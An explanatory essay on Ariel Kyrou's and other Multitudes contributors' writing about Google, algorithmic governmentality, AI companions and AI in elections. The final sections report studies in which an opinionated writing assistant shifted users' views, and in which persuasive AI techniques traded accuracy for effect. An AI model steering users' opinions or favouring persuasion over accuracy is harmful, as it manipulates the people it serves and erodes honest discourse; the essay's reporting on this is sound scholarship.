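# Ariel Kyrou on artificial intelligence in the journal Multitudes

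## Ariel Kyrou, Multitudes and the two theories behind the essays

Ariel Kyrou is a French journalist and essayist who writes about digital technology, electronic music and science fiction. Since 2009 Kyrou has published pieces in Multitudes, a French quarterly of politics, philosophy and art, on Google, robots and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound from patterns learned from large amounts of data). Much of this work concerns what Kyrou calls an imaginary, the stories, images and expectations through which a group pictures a technology and its future.

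Two theories help in reading the essays. The economist Yann Moulier Boutang's theory of cognitive capitalism concerns who profits from digital services. Algorithmic governmentality, the subject of Rouvroy and Berns's *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), concerns how such services steer their users.

### The journal and its dossiers

Multitudes is a quarterly journal founded in 2000, and it reached issue 102 in 2026. It describes itself as both theoretical and activist, in a text reproduced in Cairn.info's *Association Multitudes*. Cairn.info's *25 years and 100 issues of the journal Multitudes* (2026), the notice for a recorded talk, describes the journal's aim as renewing the outlook of a left that was mostly busy defending its past gains. Moulier Boutang directs the journal with the philosopher Sandra Laugier and the literary scholar Yves Citton.

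The notice also refers to the legacy of operaismo ("workerism"), a current of Italian Marxism that took shape in the early 1960s around the journals Quaderni rossi and Classe operaia. Its writers reversed the usual account by arguing that workers resist first and employers respond with new machines and new ways of organising work. In the 1970s Antonio Negri and others extended the idea beyond the factory, claiming that capital now drew on the whole of social life, including housework and conversation. Someone trained in this tradition asks whose activity a machine captures, and expects some of those people to be unpaid.

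Each issue has fixed sections. No. 58 (spring 2015) contains comment on current events, an artist's portfolio, a few free-standing articles and two themed dossiers. The larger dossier, the Majeure, has seven articles on new robotics, and the smaller one, the Mineure, has five on robots and care. The two dossiers do not always cover related subjects. The title theme of No. 96 (autumn 2024) was uprisings and revolutions, while its Mineure dealt with generative AI. In *Chimères*, part of that Mineure, Engelhardt, Manouach and Citton (2024) proposed widening "artificial intelligence" into "synthetic cognition".

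Coordinators choose a dossier's theme, solicit the articles and usually write an introduction. *Pour une eutopie Extra-Terrestre* (Jenvrey and Kyrou, 2024) is the introduction to the Mineure of no. 94. Jenvrey and Kyrou open with a science-fiction novella whose alien lives in a refugee camp without papers. They argue that the figure of the alien can teach people to look differently at life on Earth, and they reject its use by Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos as a reason to leave. They then explain how each of the dozen or so articles and interviews fits into that argument. The word "coordinator" never appears in the introduction, but the two speak for the dossier throughout, and this is the clearest sign of Kyrou in that role. The contents page of no. 58 names no coordinator. The 2020 Majeure on AI (no. 78) includes *De la loi des grands nombres aux grands nombres qui font la loi* (Corteel, 2020),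 an article on algorithms and voting, but Kyrou's part in that dossier is unconfirmed.

Including an article in a dossier does not imply that the editors agree with it. Müller and Simpson (2015) argued in *Réguler les robots-tueurs, plutôt que les interdire*, published in the Majeure of no. 58, that lethal autonomous weapons could reduce death and suffering in war, and that states should regulate them rather than ban them. The editors wrote in a headnote that they did not share the article's optimism about international regulation. Kyrou's robot essay starts seventeen pages later, and the dossier should not be read as his position or as a collective one.

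### What Kyrou has written

The contributor notes in the issue that carried Müller and Simpson list six books by Kyrou:

- *Techno Rebelle* (2002)
- *Paranofictions* (2007)
- *ABC Dick* (2009), on the novelist Philip K. Dick
- *Google God* (2010)
- *Ceci n'est pas un blasphème* (2015)
- *L'emploi est mort, vive le travail* ("Employment is dead, long live work", 2015), with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler

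According to the same note, Kyrou belonged to the journal's editorial collective, was editor in chief of the website Culture Mobile, and taught at the university of Versailles Saint-Quentin. Ten years later, in *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou*, Dufayet (2025) placed Kyrou on the journal's team of chief editors and added newer titles, including *Dans les imaginaires du futur* (2020) and *Philofictions* (2024).

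Kyrou's relevant contributions to Multitudes, by date:

- **Spring 2009, no. 36.** Kyrou (2009), in *La mutation androïde de Google*, examined the imaginary that drives the search company.
- **Spring 2015, no. 58.** "Les robots sont des personnes comme les autres" ("Robots are people like any others") appeared in the Majeure on new robotics.
- **2023.** Kyrou (2023), in *May conspiracies cultivate of a common world?*, started from flat-Earth believers and asked how people with irreconcilable truths might share a world.
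- **Early 2024, no. 94.** Kyrou signed the introduction with Dominiq Jenvrey, and discussed the television series *For All Mankind* with Sandra Laugier.
- **Autumn 2024, no. 96.** Baret and Kyrou (2024), in *L'IA, autrice de SF minable mais lectrice épatante*, talked about generative AI; Jean Baret is a lawyer and science-fiction writer.

Kyrou (2018) is a related article published outside the journal, in Cahiers Costech. In it, Kyrou discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then the operating system in the film *Her*, and finally Google, Silicon Valley and the novelists who write against them.

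None of this makes Kyrou a theorist of cognitive capitalism or algorithmic governmentality, and the abstract of the Google essay uses neither term. It describes a "demented" imaginary as the company's fuel, which is a claim more about belief than about profit or control. Both theories nevertheless had links to *Multitudes*. Moulier Boutang co-directs the journal, and Rouvroy and Berns published an early statement of their argument, *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique*, there in 2010.

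### Cognitive capitalism and pollination

Moulier Boutang divides the history of capitalism into a mercantile age, an industrial age and a cognitive age that is still taking shape. In the cognitive age, firms profit mainly from knowledge, cooperation and attention. Like industrial firms, they buy hours of labour and sell what workers make, but they also rely on a great deal of activity that they never pay for.

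A search engine makes a good worked example:

1. People write web pages and link to other pages that they find useful. They have their own reasons, and the search company pays for neither the pages nor the links.
2. The engine turns the links into a ranking. In PageRank, the method that Google's founders published in 1998, each page passes its own score to the pages it links to, in equal shares. A page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links passes 2 to each target; with sixty links it passes only 0.1. (The full formula also gives every page a small fixed score.) Millions of separate judgements about what is worth reading become one ordered list.
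3. Someone types a query, skips the top two results, clicks the third and does not come back. The engine can log that. One such click means very little, but a million similar ones are a good reason to move the third result up.
4. Better results attract more searchers, who leave more clicks. Advertisers pay the company to reach them.

The people in the first three steps have improved a product that somebody else sells in the fourth. They got free search in return, but no one hired them or set a price on what they added.

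Moulier Boutang's image for this is pollination. A beekeeper sells honey, but the bees also pollinate flowers as they gather nectar. The fruit harvest depends on this, yet the price of the honey doesn't reflect its value. Similarly, the by-product of people's interaction online can be worth more than anything they set out to make. Masters of Media's *Yann Moulier Boutang @ The Society of The Query* reports a talk on whether we are all Google's worker bees. On this account, Google sells a "meta-service" that depends on human contribution.

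If value comes from everybody's ordinary interaction, wages are a poor way to share it out, because they reach only people with jobs. In no. 58 Moulier Boutang tied the automation of intellectual work and the "death of employment" to a pollination income, in the same year that Kyrou and Stiegler declared employment dead in their book title. An article in Multitudes argues for an existence income on these grounds and proposes a "pollen tax" to finance it. Multitudes (2026) still included "Basic Universal Income and Pollen Tax", from no. 66 (2017), among the articles it picked to represent its first 25 years.

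A link is worth nothing to a searcher until engineers have built something that can read billions of them, and Google pays those engineers well. Kyrou seems to accept this in his book on Google. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Google God*, a review of the book, praised it for criticising the company while crediting its success partly to technical skill. The example therefore supports the modest claim that users' unpaid contributions are necessary to the product much better than the strong claim that they are the main source of the profit. A pollination income needs something closer to the strong claim if it is meant as payment for value created, but it needs neither claim if it is defended simply as a measure against poverty.

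Economists also once used orchards and hives as the textbook example of a benefit that nobody pays for, until Steven Cheung showed in 1973 that fruit growers in Washington State routinely paid beekeepers for pollination under contract. Moulier Boutang's complaint is roughly that the money goes to the beekeepers and not to the bees.

### Algorithmic governmentality

Michel Foucault used "governmentality" to mean ways of governing that shape conduct without simply commanding it. Rouvroy and Berns ask how this changes when it relies on automated statistics. They distinguish three stages but warn that in practice the stages blur together, which makes them work better.

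The process begins with collection. Governments gather data for security and budgeting, companies for marketing, and scientists for research, while individuals post a good deal about themselves. Organisations keep as much as they can by default, often before they have a use in mind. This weakens consent, because people mostly leave traces rather than hand over information, each trace looks too trivial to guard, and nobody can meaningfully agree to a purpose that does not exist yet. A purchase, a journey or a typed word loses its context and becomes a bare signal.

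Software then mines the stored data for correlations. A traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis and checks it against data, whereas machine learning derives hypotheses from the data. The output looks objective because no person appears to have decided what was relevant. Rouvroy and Berns worry that people will forget the difference between correlation and cause and make decisions about others on correlation alone, though they don't object to correlation itself. European data protection law already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, but only where the data related to an identifiable person, and profiling can work well on anonymous data.

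In the last stage, an organisation such as a bank, insurer, hospital or shop matches a person to a profile and treats them according to its predictions. People can often see the facts recorded about them but rarely the profile, which comes from patterns across many other people. The organisation also tends to act on a person's surroundings, such as the prices and offers on their screen, which makes some choices less likely without anyone having to forbid them. The whole sequence is called algorithmic governmentality, a way of governing that uses mass data to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour.

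Their everyday example is an airline ticket. You look up a flight from Brussels to Pisa that leaves in three days, and it costs 180 euros. You check a few competitors, find nothing better and come back half an hour later to a price of 230. The site has classed you as a "captive traveller", someone who needs this flight and will pay more, and the sudden rise makes you want to buy before the price climbs again. On a computer with a different internet address, the ticket still costs 180. Rouvroy and Berns are interested in how the seller triggers a reflex purchase, so that you buy without first working out what you want.

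The example is weak evidence about airlines. They name no company, introduce the figures with "let's say" and report no systematic test. Fares also rise for ordinary reasons, such as seats selling out. But the example illustrates how someone can be steered without an order, a threat or a lie.

In this theory, every interaction adds data, so the system improves with use, as the search engine does. Wrong predictions also help improve the profile, and they never discredit the method. Screening for fraud or terrorism aims to miss no true case, however many false alarms result. Profiling also weakens public argument. People could dispute the conventions behind older statistics, such as who counts as unemployed, but they have very little to dispute in a profile that shifts in real time and refers to no stated category.

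Defenders of profiling answer that this blindness to categories is its great merit, because an algorithm that ignores religion, class and ethnicity should treat people more equally than an airport guard would. Rouvroy and Berns report this argument and allow that the result looks democratic. They deny that people can be reduced to data or are wholly controlled by their devices, and they accept that designers build their own intentions and views of the world into these systems. They claim only that power now reaches people mainly through their profiles, and less through their understanding or will.

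### Who profits, and how people are steered

For Moulier Boutang, the click on the third search result is a small unpaid contribution to something a company sells, while for Rouvroy and Berns it is a trace that will help determine what the searcher sees next.

The two theories therefore call for different remedies. If Google paid every user a fair share of what the clicks were worth, that would settle most or all of the complaint about cognitive capitalism. The steering would continue, and might get worse, since people would have a reason to click more. If a tax office that sells nothing used profiles to choose whom to investigate, nobody would make a profit, so the theory of pollination gives little reason to object, but Rouvroy and Berns would object as strongly as before. The two complaints do overlap somewhat. Rouvroy and Berns also point out that insurance priced exactly to each person's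 risk would destroy the pooling of risk that makes it insurance, which is partly a question about who pays.

The theories also differ on what people are doing online. In Moulier Boutang's hopeful image of pollination, people create something valuable when they talk, link and cooperate, and the wrong lies in who profits from it. Rouvroy and Berns describe data as scraps with no meaning of their own, useful to the system because nobody needs to ask what the person meant by them. A searcher who clicks absent-mindedly provides about as much useful data for the ranking as one who has thought hard about the answer. This fits Rouvroy and Berns's account better than Moulier Boutang's, though people with something to say still had to create the pages and links that the search engine ranks.

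## Google and the dream of an artificial companion

Kyrou's first essay on Google in Multitudes is more about what the company's leaders think they are building than about who profits or who gets steered. "La mutation androïde de Google" ("Google's android mutation") appeared in no. 36 (spring 2009, pp. 104–113), in the Majeure "Google et au-delà" ("Google and beyond"). According to an announcement for the issue, if Google oppresses people, it does so gently and seductively, and they accept it for their own comfort. Kyrou also interviewed the artist Christophe Bruno for the issue.

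### The argument of the 2009 essay

The essay's abstract begins by contrasting what Google offers with what drives it. The company presents its technology and its uses as modest. For example, in a 2004 interview that Escape the Algorithm's *For WIRED* quotes, co-founder Larry Page described the search engine as a way to direct people elsewhere: "we want to get you out of Google and to the right place".

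Kyrou argues that Google is really driven by an imaginary inherited from the "strong AI" of the late 1950s, the ambition to build a machine that thinks rather than a program that does one clever thing. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Two years later Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

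Kyrou (2018), in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, repeats two quotations from Google's founders that appear in the book *Google God*. In the early 2000s, Larry Page described the ultimate search engine as at least as intelligent as human beings. In March 2004, Sergey Brin told Newsweek that people would be better off with all the world's information connected directly to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. Page's remark about getting people out of Google dates from the same year.

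For Kyrou, the symbol of this imaginary is Singularity University, a summer school that Google funded from June 2009. The singularity is the predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes explosive. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea, founded the school in 2008 with the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (Boët, *La Singularity University*, 2019). Kyrou treats as central the doctrine that life is information, because it depends on how matter is organised and not on the matter itself. This doctrine would appeal to Google, whose stated mission is to organise the world's information, because that mission has no obvious limit if living things are information too.

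With Android, its operating system for phones, Google pursues the dream of an artificial companion outside the laboratory. A desktop search engine receives what people type into it, while a phone can also record where they are and whom they call. Kyrou expects this to lead, within one or two generations, to personal information agents for a "post-PC" age. A stranger possibility is a Google AI that would "live" through robotic persons, guardian angels that know everything about us and could become, "sans rire" (no joke), our "best friends". The published English abstract mistranslates "sans rire" as "no pun intended" and says the angels "know all of us" rather than everything about us.

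### Kurzweil's case and Kyrou's objection

Kurzweil had a serious record as an engineer. Maisonneuve (2010) credited him with the first text-to-speech device and with the Kurzweil 250, a synthesizer that changed popular music in the 1980s.

Kurzweil begins his case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by plotting how much computation a thousand dollars would buy, from the electromechanical machines of around 1900 to modern chips. He found exponential growth throughout, even as engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes and tubes with transistors. He attributes this growth to feedback, in which people use each generation of tools to design the next, so it doesn't depend on any single technology lasting.

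*Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the resulting forecast as superhuman computers by 2029, an end to most poverty and disease, and "20,000 years of progress" in the twenty-first century. The last figure is based on a calculation. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, and each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, the first decade brings 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The total is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If the pace doubles every twenty years instead, the same method gives 1,240.

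The claim about life rests on a separate argument. A human body replaces most of its atoms over the years, yet the person remains, so what lasts must be a pattern. If surgeons replaced one neuron with an artificial part that did exactly the same job, then another, until none of the originals was left, and nobody, including the patient, noticed a difference at any step, it would be hard to say when the person disappeared. Anyone who accepts this has a moral reason to want the technology, since disease and death would become engineering problems. Utne Reader's *Android Nightmares* quotes Kurzweil as saying, "We will transcend all of the limitations of our biology".

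Kurzweil himself raised a difficulty with the idea that a person is only a pattern. If that is true, a perfect copy made while the original is still alive has as good a claim to be that person, yet few people would agree to die because a copy existed. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. A defender can reply that a simulated sum is still a sum. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like weather or arithmetic in this respect.

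Other critics believed the forecast but disliked it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read the proofs of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and in 2000 published a warning in Wired, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The Utne Reader columnist wanted to keep Google Search without merging with a machine, as most of Google's users probably did.

Kyrou calls the doctrine a dogma and the imaginary demented. In the 2018 article, he objects more fully that believers in the singularity present a hypothesis from fiction as science. This is a good objection to the claim that the singularity is inevitable, because past price trends may not continue. It is much weaker against the argument about patterns, which is philosophical and doesn't rest on a forecast. An idea from a novel can also be true. Kurzweil's timing has held up better than his critics expected. His forecast of human-level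 machines by about 2029 sounded eccentric in 2009, but by late 2026 serious researchers were debating dates close to it.

### *Google God* and the advertising business

In *Google God* (2010), Kyrou continued to write about the imaginary and also explained how Google makes money. According to Bortzmeyer, Kyrou argues that nobody can understand Google without knowing the books its founders and engineers read. He also gives a cultural reason for the company's success in advertising, which is that its founders disliked and distrusted it. While competitors covered their pages with enormous banners until readers were sick of them, Google chose discreet advertisements, which people tolerated, and took a large share of the market.

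Good evidence supports the distrust. In their 1998 paper on the search engine, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers", and within a few years Google was funded by advertising.

This discretion was also profitable. From 2002 Google ranked advertisements by multiplying what an advertiser offered per click by how often people were likely to click. If one firm offers two dollars a click and one viewer in a hundred clicks, Google earns two cents each time the advertisement appears. If another firm offers only one dollar but four viewers in a hundred click, Google earns four cents, so this more relevant advertisement gets the better place. In 2002 Bruno bought keywords and published short poems in place of advertisements, but Google's automated monitor stopped the campaign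 because too few people clicked. Bruno called this trade in words "semantic capitalism".

According to Bortzmeyer, Kyrou thinks that whether Google serves its users or uses them is the wrong question, and explains why with Moulier Boutang's image of the beekeeper. A beekeeper exploits the bees but needs them to thrive, and so looks after them. The bees, unlike battery chickens, come back to the hive of their own accord. In *La métaphore économique de la pollinisation*, Kyrou (2013) later called it the metaphor that "Yann Moulier Boutang and I" use about Google. Jollivet-Courtois and Moulier-Boutang (2017) worked out the economics of users' unpaid contributions.

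The beekeeper image explains how Google can be useful and exploitative at once, but it makes the relationship sound more voluntary than it is. Bees return to a hive partly because there is nowhere better nearby. Gervais, in *Google et la société de la requête*, cites an estimate that Google handled nearly 78 per cent of web searches in January 2017, with no rival above 8 per cent. A beekeeper also looks after bees only as far as it keeps the honey coming. If Google looked after its users in the same way, it would have no reason to change a service that held their attention but made them a little unhappier.

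### Does the imaginary steer the company?

In 2009 advertising brought in about 97 per cent of Google's revenue of nearly 24 billion dollars. A sceptic can therefore accept everything Kyrou reports about the founders' reading and still argue that profit, not this reading, drove Google's decisions. Most of the record fits either explanation. For example, both people who dreamed of artificial minds and people who sold advertising would want a phone platform that goes everywhere with its user. Evidence can separate the two explanations only where the dream and the profit motive would lead to different decisions, or where another company builds the same thing without the dream.

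Amazon and Apple look like such companies. In the 2018 article, Kyrou observes that both invest heavily in conversational agents, Alexa and Siri, and that their leaders hardly ever talk about godlike AI. This counts against the 2009 argument, because the commercial case for an agent was apparently enough. It isn't conclusive, though, because executives can share an imaginary without promoting it. Amazon's staff have cited the talking computer in *Star Trek* as an inspiration for Alexa, and Apple made a film in 1987 about a talking assistant in a bow tie.

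Android also has a commercial explanation, which doesn't require a theory of robotic guardian angels. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google had paid 26.3 billion dollars in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Manufacturers who wanted Google's app store on their Android phones also had to install its search service.

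Singularity University is weaker evidence than Kyrou makes it, because a rich company can sponsor such a school for the publicity. Google was its first sponsor, according to Boët, but the school is a for-profit company that awards no recognised degrees and sells its teaching largely to executives. Boët sees its sponsorships as an exchange of money and legitimacy. The blog Opinions Libres put the students' innovation projects under the heading "non singuliers" ("not singular").

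Hiring Kurzweil was a larger commitment. He joined Google at the end of 2012 as a director of engineering. In response, *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), a post on the blog mathbabe, jokingly suggested that the staff should resign. By 2017 his team was helping Gmail suggest short replies to emails, a less grand project than one might expect if the imaginary had guided its work.

The best evidence for Kyrou's argument comes from projects that lost money. Google bought eight robotics companies in late 2013 and put them under Andy Rubin, the founder of Android, who loved robots. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed at general intelligence and reported no annual profit until 2020. A company that cared only about the next few years of advertising would have had trouble justifying either purchase. But Google soon gave up on most of the robots, and in 2017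 it sold Boston Dynamics, the best known of the eight companies.

Google's public releases followed the competition more closely than the dream. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation, and left in 2021 after the company declined to release it. They founded Character.AI, where people talk to invented personalities. Google released its own chatbot only in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed its managers, and hired the two engineers back in 2024. If the founders' imaginary had determined the timing, Google should have released the chatbot before Page and Brin stopped running the company in December 2019, or soon afterwards.

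The most likely reading is that the imaginary influenced which long-term research Google funded, while revenue and competition determined what became a product. Budget papers could provide better evidence than speeches. Kyrou's argument would be much stronger if the papers showed that executives approved a project against financial advice because they believed in thinking machines, and weaker if every such project came with a forecast of advertising revenue.

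### The companion forecast in late 2026

Kyrou was mocking what he described as Google's vision of artificial friends, but part of it has come true. Google launched its voice-operated Assistant in 2016 and began moving Android users to its successor, the Gemini app, in 2024. People can talk to Gemini aloud, interrupt it and change the subject.

The agents have a great deal of information about their users, though far from everything. In August 2025 Google announced that Gemini would draw on a person's past conversations by default, unless the user turned this off. Users could also let it consult their search history. This is close to the guardian angel's memory, but it depends on accounts and permissions, and Gemini can hold records about someone without understanding them. The "post-PC" label was also premature, since many people use these assistants on a PC.

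Robotic persons have not become part of ordinary life. Gervais notes that in the book Kyrou also saw Google as heading toward computing that is present everywhere and no longer needs machines that look like computers. That description fits a voice in a phone or an earpiece much better than an android.

Friendship is harder to assess, because the figures depend heavily on what researchers count. A 2025 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media covered services built for companionship, such as Character.AI and Replika. It found that 72 per cent of US teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, counted messages instead and put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 per cent, and games and role play at 0.4 per cent. Most people apparently want help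 with a task, but a small share of a very large number of messages can still come from many people who think of the machine as a friend.

Even a complete count of these people would not show whether they are right to call it friendship. A friend can have interests that conflict with yours and can walk away. A guardian angel is supposed to be on your side alone, but Google controls Gemini. Page could once measure the site's success by how quickly people left it, but a companion succeeds, at least commercially, when people stay and talk. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, warned that users might become emotionally dependent on humanlike assistants. Kyrou's "one or two generations", counted from 2009, runs from roughly the mid-2030s to the 2060s, so most of the forecast isn't due yet.

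## Government by algorithm and the 2020 dossier on cultivating AI

An AI companion that knows its user well could also influence how that user votes. Multitudes had addressed this kind of political influence in no. 78 (spring 2020), more than two years before ChatGPT. The issue's Majeure was titled "Cultivons nos intelligences artificielles" ("Let's cultivate our artificial intelligences").

*For a critical culture of AI*, the dossier's introduction, says in its abstract that AI is discreetly everywhere, to better control and influence people, and that it arrived without democratic debate. The abstract takes this influence for granted and considers only how to respond. It asks whether throwing it all in the "digital trash" is still possible, or even desirable. It says people should dare to know these systems before they proclaim an urgent danger, and it calls for a critical culture in which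 artists, writers, engineers, mathematicians and citizens think about AI together.

Multitudes lists the introduction online without its authors' names, though leftover punctuation suggests there were three. Kyrou's part in the dossier is unconfirmed, so it is safest to treat the dossier as the journal's work.

### Citton on how computation shapes people

Kyrou did write for an earlier dossier on a related subject, in no. 62 (2016). Citton (2016) introduced that dossier in *Subjectivations computationnelles à l'erre numérique*, citing Kyrou's article for the idea that science fiction can explore the "memories of the future" already contained in present inventions. Citton's own subject is subjectivation, the process by which someone's dealings with people, institutions and machines gradually make them who they are.

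Citton describes nine ways computation affects this process, starting with the grim ones. Someone who needs unemployment benefit can try to win an official's sympathy, but can do nothing with an online form that has no box for their situation. Platforms also change what people measure themselves against. Older models, such as the good pupil or the athlete, were ideals people always felt they fell short of, whereas a platform offers ready-made behaviour that seems legitimate because many others have adopted it. Citton concludes that computation brings new forms of influence and manipulation on an unprecedented scale.

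But Citton calls this only one side of an ambivalent reality, and rejects two simple accounts of it. One treats brains, computers and media as carriers of the same flow of information, which reduces the body to the brain and the mind to binary processing. The other defines human subjectivity as what no machine can calculate. Citton illustrates this second account with the geometer Velasquez, in Jan Potocki's novel *The Manuscript Found in Saragossa*. Velasquez falls into a river while lost in calculation, and then believes that he rescued the man who pulled him out, because someone who thinks only in equations doesn't distinguish "x saved y" from "y saved x".

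Citton finds more promise in the philosopher Andy Clark's theory that the mind extends into its tools. On this theory, a notebook or phone counts as part of someone's mind if it is always at hand and they trust it without checking. Such a tool is also ideal for manipulating people, since they rarely question what they take to be their own memory.

The last of the nine relations is more speculative. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that some precisely defined numbers have digits that no program can fully compute. Luciana Parisi, another contributor to the 2016 dossier, drew on this work to suggest that computation has its own alien form of thought. This is a big step, because a limit on every program is no reason to think that any of them has a point of view. Citton's hope is more practical and assumes much less. Machines search blindly and erratically, and he hopes the odd things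 they turn up will jolt people out of their habits.

*Questioning the “intelligence” of the machines* (2020), a later piece in the journal, is about "synaptic chips", whose connections can change somewhat like those between neurons. The philosopher Catherine Malabou wants natural and artificial intelligence to enrich each other and doesn't want philosophers to rule out possibilities in advance.

### Berns and Frémineur on data that seem to copy reality

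Berns and Frémineur (2018), in *Le reste de la transparence*, discussed algorithmic governmentality, the theory Berns had developed with Rouvroy. The article appeared in the Majeure of no. 73, on the tyrannies of transparency. They contrast transparency with the older principle of publicity, which opens particular acts of government to dispute and leaves private life alone. Transparency requires everything to be visible all the time, and the resulting norms seem to come from reality itself.

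A norm that works by adjusting people's surroundings gives them nothing definite to disobey, unlike a law, which they can see and break. A law even provides for disobedience by setting a penalty.

To explain what is wrong with this, Berns and Frémineur borrow the idea of iterability from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. A word works only because people can repeat it outside its original context, and each repetition changes it a little. Data are also reused out of context. For example, an insurer may take a shop's record of a pack of nappies as a sign that the buyer has a baby, though the buyer may be an aunt. In conversation, the aunt could correct the mistake. Berns and Frémineur object to treating correlations as sufficient, as if the data were a perfect copy of reality.

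Statisticians would reply that they publish error rates because they know their models are imperfect. That answers the charge only when the person making the decision sees the error rate and the aunt has some way to appeal.

In a footnote, Berns and Frémineur add that the statistics behind apparently neutral norms can also expose the discrimination in them. This is possible only if someone records the categories that the norms claim to ignore, as a well-known case shows. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica examined risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, the software had rated 45 per cent of the Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of the white ones. The software did not take race as an input, so the reporters had to add it to the data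 to find the gap. The software's maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, which was also true. When two groups have different reoffending rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards of fairness.

### Corteel's artificial candidate

In the 2020 dossier, Mathieu Corteel applied the problem to elections, starting with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to the article's abstract, the affair revealed the "toute-puissance" (omnipotence) of algorithmic manipulation. In Corteel's account, AI targets people's emotions and the flaws in their judgement, which feeds the tyranny of the majority and dissolves already unsure individual choices into a doubtful collective one.

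Corteel's title plays on the law of large numbers, which has a classic application to voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters who choose independently between two options, one of them better. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better option, a majority of 101 voters picks it about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter's chance falls to 45 per cent, the majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong. Anything that pushes many voters' judgement slightly in the same direction can therefore do great damage. The theorem illustrates this danger but is a less accurate model of real elections, because voters are not independent and often disagree about what counts as better.

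Corteel's remedy is deliberately a little mocking. An AI that can imitate a politician well enough to fool people could also run as an openly artificial candidate. The aim is to loosen up human thinking rather than digitise it, and to awaken a collective intelligence that would protect citizens against the "tyranny of the average". The subtitle refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a hidden person from a hidden machine by questioning both. Voters who questioned an artificial candidate would get similar practice. If it answered everything fluently and agreeably, they might notice how often human candidates do the same.

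Something like this has since happened in the 2024 British general election, when the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that discussed policy with residents. He won 179 votes. The artists behind Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022, came closer to Corteel's mockery by making its leader a chatbot trained on the publications of fringe parties. Neither project measured whether anyone judged politicians better afterwards.

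### Designing AI differently

*Pour un design alternatif de l'IA ?* (Stanley, Lehni and Masure, 2020), the dossier's most practical piece, is an interview about "Thinking Machines", a workshop that the designers Jürg Lehni and Douglas Edric Stanley ran for students in Geneva between September 2019 and January 2020. The students built a production line for stories from old and new tools, including a computer-vision library from 2000 and a drawing program. Lehni remarks that traditional programs are sometimes more powerful than neural networks.

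Stanley was most interested in a tool that laid out text on screen from a hand drawing, so that a designer needed only fingers, pencil and paper. Stanley contrasted it with Adobe's habit of adding AI to the menus of existing software. Lehni preferred a writing aid based on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. It suggested the next sentence as the writer typed, and the writer could accept or reshape the suggestion. "I'm still the author, but I don't type every word," Lehni said. Stanley liked the idea of augmenting the mind but wasn't sure whether the aid would produce better texts or only produce them faster.

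The two designers also wanted to collaborate with AI rather than automate work. Lehni mentions Spawn, a system that the musician Holly Herndon and the artist Mat Dryhurst "raised" in their flat for two years by talking to it as if to a child. He admits the resulting album, *Proto* (2019), sounded odd. Machine learning felt to him like handling material through the gloves of a laboratory box. The designers also say that artists lacked the computers and data to train a system properly, perhaps for another ten years. By 2023 hobbyists could already adapt downloadable models on a single graphics card, but they still depended on large companies to train those models.

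Lehni's writing aid leaves the last word to the writer, but an experiment suggests that this is a weak safeguard against steering. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Although they could reject every suggestion, these people argued for that side more often, and in a later survey their own opinions had moved towards it. Another article on the journal's site, about animals, humans and AI, makes a related point. Multitudes summarises it as arguing that people fear AI as an animal fears a predator, when the threat is very often human.

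### How well AI persuades

Corteel's claim about manipulation combines two ideas, that AI can change political opinions and that it does so by exploiting each person's weak points. The evidence for the second is poor. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common methods, and that its own staff had some doubts about how well they worked. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) tested political targeting with GPT-4 on 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive on average, but tailoring them to a reader's characteristics made them no more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Personalising the arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, while packing them with factual claims had a large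 effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The first idea has much better support. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

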